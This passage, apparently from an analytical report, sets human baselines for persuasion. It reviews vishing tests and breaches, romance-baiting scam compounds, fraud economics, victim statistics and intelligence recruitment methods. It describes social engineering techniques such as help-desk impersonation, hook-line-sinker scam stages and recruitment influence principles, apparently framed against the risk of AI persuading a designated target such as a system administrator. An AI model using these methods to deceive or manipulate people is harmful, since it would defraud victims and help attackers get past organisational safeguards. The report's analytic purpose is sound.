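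Figures for telephone tests are much scarcer. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median click rate in simulations using calls and text messages was 40% higher than in email simulations. Keepnet, a testing firm that contributed some of the data, puts the median for phones at about 2%, which implies about 1.4% for email, a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. The result for phones rests on only 35 campaigns. In Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the founder of Keepnet, which sells call and text simulations, says that most companies' awareness programmes still measure email alone.

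This 2% is lower than the 40% at Twente largely because the two figures measure different things. The Twente figure covers people who answered the phone, and the callers stayed on the line to guide them through the installation. Verizon's figure combines calls with text messages, which come with no such guidance. The 53% that Social-Engineer LLC reports for its own clients also covers only completed calls. For someone who has answered and is talking to a live caller, a rate in the tens of per cent is more realistic than 2%.

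### Intrusions that began with a telephone call

Real intrusions show what a caller can achieve without the limits of a test, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, of which 6% began with pretexting, often by voice, and 16% with phishing. Software flaws were the way in for 31%, so intruders who can't talk their way in often have other options.

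Some attackers call an employee and pretend to be from the IT department, while others call the IT help desk and pretend to be an employee. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes researchers on both methods. In the first half of 2025, attackers in one campaign tricked employees into giving up passwords and authorising a malicious application, and the employees' organisations later received extortion demands. A different group, active since at least early 2022, asked help desks to reset passwords and change the settings for multi-factor authentication, the extra check (such as a code sent to a phone) that should make a stolen password useless. Industry reports attribute the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts to a help-desk call of this kind, and Keepnet cites an estimated impact of about $100 million.

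A Dutch case is unusually well documented because the police have a recording. In February 2026, someone posing as an IT worker called the customer service department of Odido, a telephone company. Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026) reports that the first call failed and employees received a warning about possible fraud. Another call succeeded the next day. According to the police, quoted in Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026), the caller used so much internal terminology that the employee believed he was a colleague. The employee entered a username and password on a fake login page, then passed on a verification code. The intruders stole data on about 6.2 million people, according to NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026).

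Odido's staff had been warned more recently than anyone at Twente, and after a real attempt, but one employee still fell for the call. The caller used internal terms fluently, which fits what Tu and colleagues found about stories from inside the organisation, although one case can't show which detail persuaded the employee.

*How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) lists other firms that intruders breached in similar ways, including Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral. Whittaker, a journalist who has covered such groups for years, writes that the top voice phishers do not use AI. If so, these intrusions count toward the human baseline.

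Not every caller is an expert, however. SecurityBrief US reports that the security firm ReliaQuest found the criminal group ShinyHunters recruiting paid contractors to follow scripts, while core members keep the more sensitive work. These contractors are much like the Twente students, except that they face legal risk and work for people who know how to use a stolen password.

IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on attacks that accelerated sharply around August 2026. The callers sometimes return to an organisation weeks after a failed attempt. If the Twente results are any guide, the effect of a warning may have worn off by then.

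### One employee or any employee

An organisation can be easy to deceive even if most of its employees are not. If calls are independent and nobody raises the alarm, a caller who reaches ten people has a 99% chance of deceiving at least one at Twente's rate for unwarned staff. At the rate for warned staff, the chance is still about 85%, so a warning that more than halves the risk for each employee does little to protect the employer. The DEF CON contestants succeeded at 14 of 15 companies for much the same reason, and the intruders at Odido needed only a second call.

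None of this helps an attacker who needs one particular person. The best available estimate of the chance that a named employee who answers the telephone will comply is 40% without a warning and 17% with one. That estimate applies only if she resembles the people at Twente and the request is similar. She may well differ from them, since the 48-person study left out professors, secretaries and support staff, and none of the experiments singled out people with unusual access, such as system administrators or finance directors. Such people may be more wary or more practised at refusing. Rates for small requests may also not carry over to large ones, since the insurance company's employee was willing to discuss a cheque but would not redirect the money.

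A named target might also be more vulnerable than these averages suggest, because an attacker who cares about only one person can spend weeks on research and choose a story that fits her, while the Twente students used one script for everybody. In *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*, Markovic (2026) reports on criminals' calls to executives. But nobody has published how many executives hung up, and no controlled study has tested a skilled caller who had time to prepare for a designated target.

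An attacker who only needs an administrator's account can sometimes avoid the problem by calling the help desk and pretending to be her. Anyone who works there can let him in, so he has several possible targets instead of one, and it no longer matters how well she would have resisted. But this works only for things the help desk controls. Its staff can reset her password, but they can't tell him what she knows or do him a favour that only she can do.

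## Confidence frauds and romance scams

A confidence fraudster may spend months winning someone's trust and then ask for everything the victim owns, whereas a caller posing as a technician needs an employee's trust for only a few minutes. Researchers have described the methods of confidence fraud well, but it is much harder to find out how often they work, because fraudsters choose whom to pursue and nobody outside the fraud counts the people they drop.

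### The stages of a confidence trick

The American linguist David Maurer described the confidence trick in *The Big Con* (1940), drawing on interviews with con men. Goffman's *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952) gives a shorter account. One member of a team spots a likely victim, whom con men call the mark, and arranges to meet him socially. Once the mark trusts his new friends, they let him in on a bet that they claim to have fixed in his favour but have actually fixed against him. They let him win a little money and then persuade him to stake much more. He loses it all through an "accident" or a "mistake", and the team disappears.

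The mark has good reason to doubt what near-strangers tell him about a fixed bet, but he has already won once, and that win is the only part of their story he can check.

Goffman was most interested in what happens after the mark loses his money. A mark who complains to the police or chases the team is bad for business, so one con man may stay behind to console him, which the trade called "cooling the mark out". In Goffman's view, the size of the loss explains only part of the mark's anger. Many marks thought of themselves as shrewd and saw the bet as a chance to prove it. Such a mark loses that self-image along with his money, so the con man has to offer him another way of seeing himself.

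Neither Maurer nor Goffman establishes how often cons succeeded. Maurer relied on the accounts of con men, who had reason to remember their successes, and Frank Abagnale's memoir shows that such accounts can be unreliable. Goffman used the con mainly as a model for other humiliations, such as losing a job or having a marriage proposal rejected, and gave no figures.

The psychologist Monica Whitty's 2013 model of online dating fraud follows a similar order. The fraudster presents an ideal partner, builds up the relationship, and then asks for money, often for an invented emergency. The requests can continue for as long as the victim believes the story, and the victim may later lose money to another fraud. Unlike Goffman's marks, who thought they were getting away with something, these victims think they are helping someone they love, so the fraudster doesn't need to let them win anything first.

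A romance-baiting scam combines the two, using affection to lead the victim into a rigged investment.

### Inside a scam compound

Criminal syndicates now run romance-baiting scams on an industrial scale, largely from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Many of the workers are trafficking victims, and managers threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five scam victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

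Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of the scam hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers contact strangers in large numbers, for example through dating profiles or texts that seem to have gone to the wrong number. A survivor from a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, said that in the first few conversations workers had to learn facts such as the target's job, family background, daily schedule and investing experience. The team then decided whether to continue.

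The line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker sends frequent personal messages, takes an interest in the victim's life and gradually shares details of an invented life. Another survivor from Myawaddy posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The syndicate chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask for details, and because a woman with her own money wouldn't seem to be after theirs. The worker slowly brings up investing, as something the new friend happens to be good at.

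In the sinker, senior staff take over the most valuable victims and move them to a fake investment platform. The platform shows early gains, much as Goffman's con men let the mark win a little first, and victims can often withdraw some of the money. The staff then press for larger and more urgent investments. A victim who tries to withdraw a large sum faces invented fees, a frozen account or a "system error".

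The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by survivors and staffing figures confirmed by people in its personnel department. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The other 13%, about 39 people, handled the sinker, general management, money laundering and technical systems, so fewer than 39 were closing frauds. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, which is a lot to infer from one division. The handover is better supported, since Gressel and colleagues report it across all 145 insider accounts.

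This division of labour makes it harder to say what a "human professional" is. Most of the people who win victims' trust are recruits, often unwilling ones, who follow a playbook that compensates for a lack of social skill. Insiders said that closing the fraud takes improvisation and a good reading of the victim's emotions, and that managers trust only their most skilled people with it. A comparison of AI with human operators in romance-baiting, such as the researchers' own one-week trial, therefore has to specify whether the human baseline is a new recruit with a playbook, a senior closer or the whole division.

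It is also unclear how much of the recruits' success comes from the playbook and how much from the choice of victims. Workers look for people who are wealthy and receptive. They judge wealth from a person's job, lifestyle and assets, and receptiveness from signs such as loneliness, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, so even an average talker might do well with those who remain.

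The syndicates have less need than Goffman's con men to console their victims. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught, and a victim on another continent can't pursue them. Instead, the syndicates try to take more money. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, scammers charge "taxes" and fees on withdrawals before disappearing. Victims may later hear from someone offering to help recover the lost funds, which is another scam.

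The interviews are good evidence of how the compounds work, because people in different jobs and places described the same procedure. They are weaker evidence of how victims experience the scam, since all five victims came from one Chinese peer-support group. They also don't show how many strangers the workers contacted for each one who paid.

### Why an implausible opening can pay

Scam compounds filter people during conversation, which takes time, but a fraudster can also filter them with the first message. Herley uses this idea to explain why so many scam emails promise a share of a West African fortune, even though Nigeria is now widely associated with such scams. On one website that collects these emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country.

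Sending a million emails costs almost nothing. The expense starts when people reply, because the fraudster has to correspond with each of them. Let C be the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays, G the net gain from someone who does, and d the share of payers among those who reply. Pursuing everyone who replies makes money on average if

d × G > (1 − d) × C

which rearranges to

d > C / (G + C)

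If C is $20 and G is $1,980, at least 1% of the people who reply must pay for the fraudster to break even. Suppose he can choose between two emails. The invented figures below show how the less convincing one can be more profitable.

| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who pay | 60 | 30 |
| Gain from those who pay | $118,800 | $59,400 |
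| Cost of those who don't | $198,800 | $9,400 |
| Result | $80,000 loss | $50,000 profit |

The implausible email loses half of the people who would have paid, but it also puts off 95% of those who would have wasted the fraudster's time by replying without paying. Its success rate is half as high among recipients (0.003% against 0.006%), though ten times as high among people who reply (6% against 0.6%). Someone who saw only the rate among people who reply might think the fraudster had become more persuasive.

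This result depends on the cost of conversation. If each fruitless correspondence cost the fraudster less than about $6 and nothing else changed, the plausible email would earn more. If conversation were free, the fraudster would have no reason to put anyone off. A system that could hold these conversations for almost nothing would make many more people worth pursuing, even if it were no more persuasive than a recruit in a scam compound.

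Herley also shows that a fraudster who wants the highest profit should ignore many people who would have paid. Suppose he can score people in advance, and a random payer scores higher than a random non-payer 90% of the time. Suppose also that a success earns him nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of the population would pay, he does best by pursuing 82% of those potential payers, along with some people who won't pay. If only 1% would pay, he should pursue just 34% of them, because reaching the rest would mean spending too much on people who won't pay. A tenfold drop in potential payers therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold. Many people who have never lost money to this kind of fraud may have avoided it only because pursuing them would have been unprofitable.

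A fraudster with little money has to be even more selective. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds on average. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail. The fraudster would then have lost $20,000 and couldn't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that it explains the Nigerian emails. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which emails bring in money. The familiar story might be the easy choice for inexperienced scammers, most of whom fail, while a smaller number of better emails earn more. Settling this would take the accounts of fraudsters who had tried both kinds of email.

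The psychologist Daniel Simons told WNYC Studios that some scams instead target people who are less sceptical because the request resembles what they deal with every day. The payroll calls at Arizona State University did better than the tax calls for much the same reason. The compounds' opening messages aren't absurd either, so they support Herley's general point about filtering but not his explanation of the Nigerian emails.

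### What surveys and loss figures can tell us

Surveys, unlike complaints to the authorities, also cover people who never complained. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, asked 8,369 people in 12 countries whether they had been the target of a scam in the past year and, if so, whether they had lost money. On average across the countries, half of those who had encountered a scam had not reported it. The share of internet users who said they had lost money averaged 15%, with 7% in South Korea and 25% in South Africa, the highest of the 12.

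These are success rates per person per year, rather than per attempt, so someone who ignored 200 messages and fell for one counts as a victim. The rates also cover every sort of scam. The two most common were online shopping and money-making scams, and a fake shop doesn't have to befriend its victims. The answer options in Houtti and colleagues' survey separate people who were approached from people who lost money, but not people who ignored the fraudster from those who talked to him for a month and then backed out. So the survey can't show at which stage most attempts fail.

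Even the 15% figure is probably too low. Houtti and colleagues cite studies in which only about half of known fraud victims acknowledged the fraud when asked.

The FBI received 23,159 complaints about romance and confidence fraud in 2025, reporting losses of $929 million, about $40,100 per complaint. The FTC reports that romance scams cost people $1.48 billion that year, or "$2,020 per person". (Its consumer alert prints "million", but reported losses had passed $1.1 billion by the end of September.) The $2,020 must be a median, since a mean that low would imply more than 700,000 victims.

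Losses to romance scams are very unequal. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) gives FTC data for the first nine months of 2025, when 33,914 people reported losing money to a romance scam. The median loss was about $2,050, but the total was $1.162 billion, which makes the mean about $34,300. Half of these people lost about $2,050 or less, so the other half lost more than $66,000 each on average and accounted for at least 97% of the total.

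Nobody knows how much of the total went to romance-baiting scams. The FBI recorded another 72,984 complaints about investment fraud, with losses of $8.65 billion, or about $118,500 per complaint. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of reported losses, more than any other source. Scammers often make contact through texts, social media or dating apps, and a victim might reasonably file under either romance or investment. Other victims respond to an advertisement or join an investment group, with no romance involved.

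The largest losses may also understate how far the victims would have gone. According to the FTC, when people move money after a fake security alert, often from a "bank", the only limit on their losses is often the money they have available. Once someone has handed over everything, the loss measures her savings rather than the fraudster's influence. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* described a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

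Some official statistics also give the share of reports that involved a loss, which is easy to mistake for a success rate. Quartz (2026) gives this share for imposter scams in the US, and Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre gives it for all scams.

| Reports | Share with a loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scams, US, January to September 2025 | 61% | about $2,050 |
| Imposter scams, US, 2025 | about 20% | $700 |
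| All scams, Australia, 2025 | 14% | A$400 |

Of the romance scams people report, 61% involve a loss, but this overstates how often scammers succeed because people mostly don't report approaches they ignored. A stranger's friendly message gives them little to report, whereas they can recognise a fake toll demand and report it before paying. The share of reports involving a loss can also change when fraudsters do nothing differently. Among all fraud reports to the FTC, it rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. Fraudsters may have become more persuasive, or people may have become less likely to report failed attempts.

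Average losses are also hard to compare. Australians who reported romance scams lost a little over A$8,500 on average in 2025, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026), far less than the American mean. The gap could reflect less successful fraudsters, poorer victims or a different mix of people who report.

The number of people approached in romance scams and romance-baiting scams is unknown, so no success rate is available. The syndicates might be able to calculate one from their records. Social media companies might be able to count some of the opening messages, since 60% of the romance scams in FTC data began on their platforms, according to The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*. But much of the later conversation moves to private messaging apps, and the payment goes through a bank or cryptocurrency exchange,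 so no single company sees the whole fraud.

### Are victims unusually gullible?

The claim that scam victims are gullible is worth testing only if it means that they were more credulous than other people before the scam began. If "gullible" just means having fallen for a scam, every victim is gullible by definition.

Some evidence suggests that scam victims are unusually credulous. *Phishing, Personality Traits and Facebook* (2013) summarises University of Exeter research based on interviews and questionnaires with victims, who said they found persuasion hard to resist and did not discriminate much between the offers they answered. Some fell for scams repeatedly. Herley's argument also implies that the few people who answer an absurd email and go on to pay are unusually credulous, because the email has put off almost everybody else.

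But the Exeter victims described themselves after the loss, when anyone might conclude they had been too trusting. Some also said they had treated the offer as a gamble, with a small stake and a large possible prize. That may be a bad bet, but people who make it know they might lose.

Houtti and colleagues list overconfidence among the factors that earlier research, including Whitty's, has linked to falling for scams. Goffman's shrewd marks would count as overconfident. Houtti and colleagues also list emotional distress and financial strain, which can affect people who are usually careful.

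Differences between countries also suggest that circumstances matter. Across the 12 countries in the survey, people in countries with lower national income per person tended to be more likely to have lost money (a rank correlation of −0.73). South Africans were more than three times as likely as South Koreans to report a loss, and a difference in gullibility seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Money-making scams were more common in the poorer countries, where such offers may be harder to turn down. However, the correlation is based on only 12 countries and can't show which individuals within a country are most at risk.

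In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 and over made about 29% of the online fraud complaints that gave an age, which is close to their share of American adults, despite their reputation as easy victims. Their losses were much larger, averaging about $38,000 per complaint across all types of internet crime, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people tend to have more savings, so the larger losses don't show that they are easier to deceive.

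Fraudsters may also put more effort into deceiving older people. In an experiment with 296 email fraudsters, *Fraudsters target the elderly* (2024) found that the fraudsters engaged significantly more with an automated system when it used the profile of an elderly woman. Such extra effort would lead to more older victims even if people of all ages were equally easy to persuade.

The claim that victims are unusually gullible is partly true of romance-baiting scams, because the syndicates select for trust. Their workers look for people with little scepticism and drop those who keep expressing doubts, so the remaining victims should be more trusting than average. But the workers also look for loneliness, money and prompt replies. A widower who answers every message the same evening may be lonelier than his neighbour but no more credulous. The evidence better fits a group of people who were receptive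 to a particular story at a particular time than a permanently gullible minority.

### Someone the fraudster can't drop

Fraud is the clearest evidence that one person can be influenced very deeply. Text messages alone, or nearly alone, have led some people to trust a stranger enough to hand over money they spent decades saving. This is true whatever the success rate, which is unknown.

The same record is a poor guide to what would happen to a designated target, such as the only administrator with access to a certain system. Compounds drop people who reply rarely, keep doubting or show no warmth, but an attacker who needs that administrator would have to continue. Suppose a compound contacts 10,000 people and drops 9,900 of them. If another three months of effort would have won over 1% of those dropped, the compound has missed 99 victims; if it would have won over 20%, the compound has missed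 1,980. Dropping them could make sense in either case for a business that has easier people to talk to, and the number of actual victims would be the same.

The administrator might also be someone a scam compound would have kept as a target, for example because she is lonely, newly in debt, or proud of never having been fooled.

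## Recruiting agents for intelligence services

Intelligence officers work for a service, and agents are the outsiders they persuade to spy for it. An officer who wants a particular secret can ask only the few people with access to it, so recruitment is the clearest case of influence over a designated target.

The officer may still have a little choice of whom to recruit. A former senior US intelligence official, quoted by Stars and Stripes in 2025, said that in the Chinese embassy in the US, the CIA most wants to recruit the code clerk rather than the ambassador, because communications staff have access to key systems. An embassy may have more than one person with that access, but it won't have thousands.

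Recruiters also ask for far more than testers or fraudsters do. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, Burkett points out that agents risk death or a long prison sentence. Exposed agents who escape both will almost certainly lose their jobs and reputations. Potential agents also have a reason to leave the work to others, because a citizen who hates her government would benefit from its fall whether or not she had stolen any documents herself.

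### The recruitment cycle

Burkett divides the work into six steps. The first is spotting, or finding people who could supply information that analysts and policymakers want. According to *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023), Cold War officers did this partly with classified telephone directories of government employees, which they got from contacts and existing agents.

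The officer next assesses whether the person has access to the secret, what might move her to share it and whether she could cope with a double life. Services sometimes hid microphones in officials' homes and embassies, hoping to hear about an unhappy marriage, money problems or doubts about the government. Cunliffe notes that only a fraction of the CIA's bugging operations produced anything meaningful. CIA officer Henry Crumpton spent six months on a risky operation that produced nothing, and decided that in future he would first find out how much his target liked to talk.

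The internet has made these two steps easier. Cunliffe cites David Gioe, a former CIA officer, who argues that sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn can reveal personal details that officers might once have needed weeks or months of meetings to learn. Stolen databases can reveal even more. After Chinese intelligence hacked the US government's personnel office, a former American counterintelligence chief said China had a list of most, if not all, government employees and contractors with access to classified information. Russia bans its security officers from posting online about themselves or their work, so LinkedIn is probably more useful to Russian and Chinese services than to Western ones.

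A service can also message large numbers of people on LinkedIn and talk to whoever answers. This is close to how a scam compound works. The recipients are interchangeable, at least until one turns out to know something useful. A count of these messages would show how many people the service tried to reach, but not how many agreed to spy.

In the third step, developing, the officer builds a relationship, moving from acquaintance to friend to confidant. Burkett thinks the prospective agent should come to see the officer as one of the few people who truly understand him, and perhaps the only one. The middle stage of a romance-baiting scam has a similar aim, but a recruiter still needs the agent's trust years after making the request.

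The fourth step is recruitment itself, when the officer asks the person to become an agent. Burkett reprints advice from the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, which told its officers to sound people out with half-suggestions, test their reactions thoroughly before coming into the open, and leave themselves a way out in case of refusal. An officer who follows this advice will usually have a good idea of the answer before asking openly.

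In the handling stage that follows, the officer trains the agent, sets tasks and collects the results. Burkett lists signs of how much influence an officer has, such as whether the agent names his own sources, declares some subjects off limits, or knowingly hands over things that would get him into trouble. Two agents who both agreed to be recruited could differ greatly on these measures.

In the last step, the officer ends the contact or passes the agent to a colleague. Some agents burn out or begin making mistakes that endanger everyone involved. A handover shows how much of the agent's trust was in the service rather than in the first officer alone.

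According to Cunliffe, recruitment is often the hardest part of espionage because the officer and the target start with no trust in each other. The target may be a "dangle", someone the other side's security service has planted to waste the officer's time or set a trap. In Cold War Moscow, surveillance made every meeting dangerous, so officers wanted to be surer of someone before meeting them, but they had few ways to do that without meetings. Cunliffe calls this the tradecraft paradox and expects it to hinder online recruitment in Russia and China as well.

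### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

According to Burkett, the average CIA officer would attribute spying to money, ideology, compromise and ego (MICE).

Motives for spying include money, ideology, compromise and ego. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna from 1953 because he had a wife and a mistress to support. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction and took no salary. Compromise means blackmail, or an offer to rescue someone from the consequences of a mistake. Ego covers people such as an army officer passed over for promotion, who may want recognition or revenge.

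The public record suggests that money matters less than its place at the head of the list implies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for a US defence research centre, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Money was a motive for 41% of those who began before 1980, 45% of those who began in the 1980s and 28% of those who began later. In the last group, 68% received no payment, though some had hoped for it. The shares for money as a motive depend heavily on how a researcher classifies motives. An earlier report by Herbig, cited by Burkett, put the figure for the 1980s at 74%.

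Blackmail seems to be rarer and less useful than films suggest. Burkett writes that coerced agents tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment, so CIA training discourages coercion. Informers for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, acted mostly out of ideals, less often for material gain and least often because of blackmail, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek.

### Burkett's alternative

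Burkett objects that officers trained in MICE learn to look for weaknesses and use them for control. An officer who decides that an agent is motivated by money may treat a committed ally like hired help, and threaten to stop the payments when the agent disobeys. Burkett would rather train officers in the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence.

| Principle | The idea | Burkett's example from espionage |
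|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should repay a favour | The officer helps with a visa and can later ask for something in return |
| Authority | People tend to comply with those who seem powerful or expert | The officer's cover is a government post or a successful business |
| Scarcity | An opportunity seems more valuable if it may disappear | The officer presents spying as a fleeting chance to act on one's beliefs |
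| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said or done | Someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory is readier to hand over a secret |
| Liking | People say yes more easily to those they like or resemble | Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of his older brother |
| Social proof | People look to others to judge what is normal | The officer mentions earlier agents, such as Ryszard Kuklinski, who helped to free their countries |

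MICE lists reasons a person might have for spying, while Cialdini's principles describe how an officer can influence that person. Popov's case fits both. He needed money, but his brother had opposed the Soviet regime, and Burkett thinks the resemblance helps to explain why Popov worked for Kisevalter. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, still treats the four MICE motives as the classic ones in *Espionage in Our AI Future*.

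Burkett also argues that the new approach rests on decades of experiments, which is true of the principles but much less true of their use in recruiting spies. Cialdini illustrates reciprocation with a boy scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket, then quickly suggested a one-dollar chocolate bar instead. Cialdini bought two, even though he doesn't like chocolate. Treason is a far more serious request, and no ethical experiment could test whether the principles would persuade someone to commit it. Some of the principles fail even in easier settings. In the University of Twente's experiments on office keys, strangers who claimed authority did no better than those who didn't.

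The evidence for commitment comes from a setting with higher stakes. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got captured American airmen to confess on film to war crimes they hadn't committed. According to research that Burkett cites, the interrogators first asked for a mild criticism, such as that life in the United States wasn't perfect, then had the prisoners write it down, expand on it and defend it. Some came to believe their confessions for a time. But the prisoners couldn't walk away from the conversation, and Burkett accepts that the method didn't work on all of them.

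Neither list shows how well officers perform. Burkett explains famous cases after the fact and doesn't compare officers trained in the two approaches. The CIA calls its best recruiters "natural", and Burkett complains that its trainers therefore miss the chance to teach those recruiters' skills to others.

### Volunteers and recruits

Some of the most valuable agents in history volunteered. *A New Clandestine Service*, a critique of the CIA by its former officer Gerecht, argues that this was how the agency usually gained agents from the hardest targets. Former officers of the CIA's Soviet division told Gerecht that every important Soviet agent of the Cold War was a "walk-in", someone who came to the CIA and offered to help. Burton Gerber, who once ran the division, admitted that the few Soviets its officers did recruit had never been valuable. Gerecht adds that the CIA hid this from its trainees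 and let them think that an officer on the diplomatic cocktail circuit could find and recruit a KGB man.

Gerecht wanted to overhaul the CIA and relied on what colleagues told him, so the word "every" may be an exaggeration. But writers less critical of the CIA broadly agree with him. Cunliffe, an academic, writes that Western services successfully ran only a handful of agents inside Moscow, mainly volunteers. Mulligan says many of the most valuable agents for the United States and other countries began as walk-ins.

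Herbig's data on Americans who spied for others allow a rough count.

| When the spying began | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by friends or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 (51%) | 26 (39%) | 7 (10%) |
| 1980–1989 | 47 (64%) | 15 (20%) | 12 (16%) |
| 1990–2015 | 39 (59%) | 16 (24%) | 11 (17%) |

Over the whole period, 58% volunteered and foreign services recruited 28%. The other 14% joined through a friend or relative who already had their trust, which an intelligence officer would have needed months to build.

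The data cover only people the authorities identified, and volunteers are probably easier to identify. Volunteers most commonly contacted a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies a would-be spy is likely to contact. The FBI also catches would-be spies by posing as buyers. In the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, the authorities intercepted 39% of offenders before they passed on anything. Before 1980, when volunteers and recruits were almost equal in number, they intercepted only 9%. The share of recruits among spies who actually delivered secrets is therefore likely to be higher than 28%, and well-trained recruits may be missing from the data.

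Gerecht's argument is about value, though, which Herbig's count doesn't measure. The best reply is that a volunteer still has to be persuaded to provide most of what makes him valuable. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer trying to avoid bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information about suspected double agents for $50,000. He meant to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence there, paid him and made no threats. Cherkashin told him that the KGB's only real concern was his safety, and that it couldn't protect him without knowing which of its own people might inform on him. Ames then wrote down the names of almost every CIA agent in the Soviet Union. He went on spying for nine years, for an estimated $2.7 million.

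Burkett takes this account from the memoirs of Cherkashin, who is unlikely to have understated his own skill. But Ames had come for one payment and had already received it when he wrote the list, so money alone poorly explains why he wrote it. An officer who had just thanked him and let him leave would have obtained much less.

Gerecht similarly concedes that CIA officers occasionally persuaded Soviets who wanted to defect to go home and spy instead. These people had volunteered to leave, but they had to be persuaded to stay in a job where discovery could mean execution, so classing them simply as volunteers overlooks the hardest persuasion in the case.

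Officers also have to recognise which volunteers are worth having. Most walk-ins are deranged, dishonest, planted by the other side or otherwise useless, according to Mulligan, but a service can't risk turning away a useful one. Some offers are hard to notice. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in Copenhagen, assumed Danish intelligence had bugged his embassy, so he telephoned his wife and complained about the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Cunliffe describes this as his first deliberate signal to the West, and notes that the KGB could have staged the same call as a trap.

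If Gerecht is even roughly right, professionals with large budgets seldom won over a valuable Soviet official who wasn't already leaning their way. The human baseline for the hardest kind of targeted influence would then be lower than spy fiction suggests. Poor persuasion is one possible reason, and lack of access to targets is another. Writing about Islamist groups, Gerecht says that the CIA's main problem in the 1990s was that its officers couldn't meet terrorists, or even people who might remotely know someone who associated with them.

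### Refusals and missing denominators

No intelligence service appears to have published a success rate per pitch, the share of people who agreed when an officer openly asked them to spy. Stars and Stripes reports that the CIA's recruitment numbers are highly classified. Even the internal figures may be unreliable, since Gerecht accuses CIA officers of habitually exaggerating their recruitments and sometimes of fraud.

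The closest thing to a success rate for recruitment comes from the Stasi. By 1989 it had about 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or one for about every 90 East Germans, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*. There are no reliable figures for refusals, according to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Vertiefung A*, a worksheet for schools, but it cites estimates that at least a third of the people the Stasi approached never cooperated. These estimates imply that the Stasi succeeded with at most about two thirds of the people it approached.

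That is a high rate, but the Stasi had advantages that a foreign service lacks. It investigated candidates' political views, private lives and families before approaching them, and more than half of its informers belonged to the ruling party. It was also their own country's secret police, and fear of reprisals was one of the reasons people agreed. Many informers only had to report on the people around them. One whose file appears in the worksheet was a 17-year-old schoolgirl. If a pupil or factory worker refused, the Stasi could often ask someone else in the same class or workshop.

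Even so, a third or more avoided cooperating. A foreign officer has no power over an official's career and asks for something much more dangerous, so the same sort of approach would presumably be refused more often.

A foreign service could still have a high success rate per pitch, because its officers try not to ask until they expect a yes. Suppose an officer spots 200 people, gets to know 40, befriends ten and openly asks four, of whom three agree. The success rate is 75% per pitch but 1.5% per person spotted. The officer has dropped most of the difficult people before asking, much as a scam compound does. The officer's ability to recruit a designated target could be measured only on people who had the secret and could not be dropped, and a career may include very few of them.

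Herbig's figures don't give a success rate either, because the number of pitches is unknown. Foreign services recruited 57 of the known American offenders over 69 years, which is less than one a year. If those services had pitched ten Americans a year, their success rate would be about 8%. If they had pitched 100 a year, it would be 0.8%. Recruits who were never caught would raise both rates by an unknown amount. The data show that cold recruitment sometimes works, but not how often.

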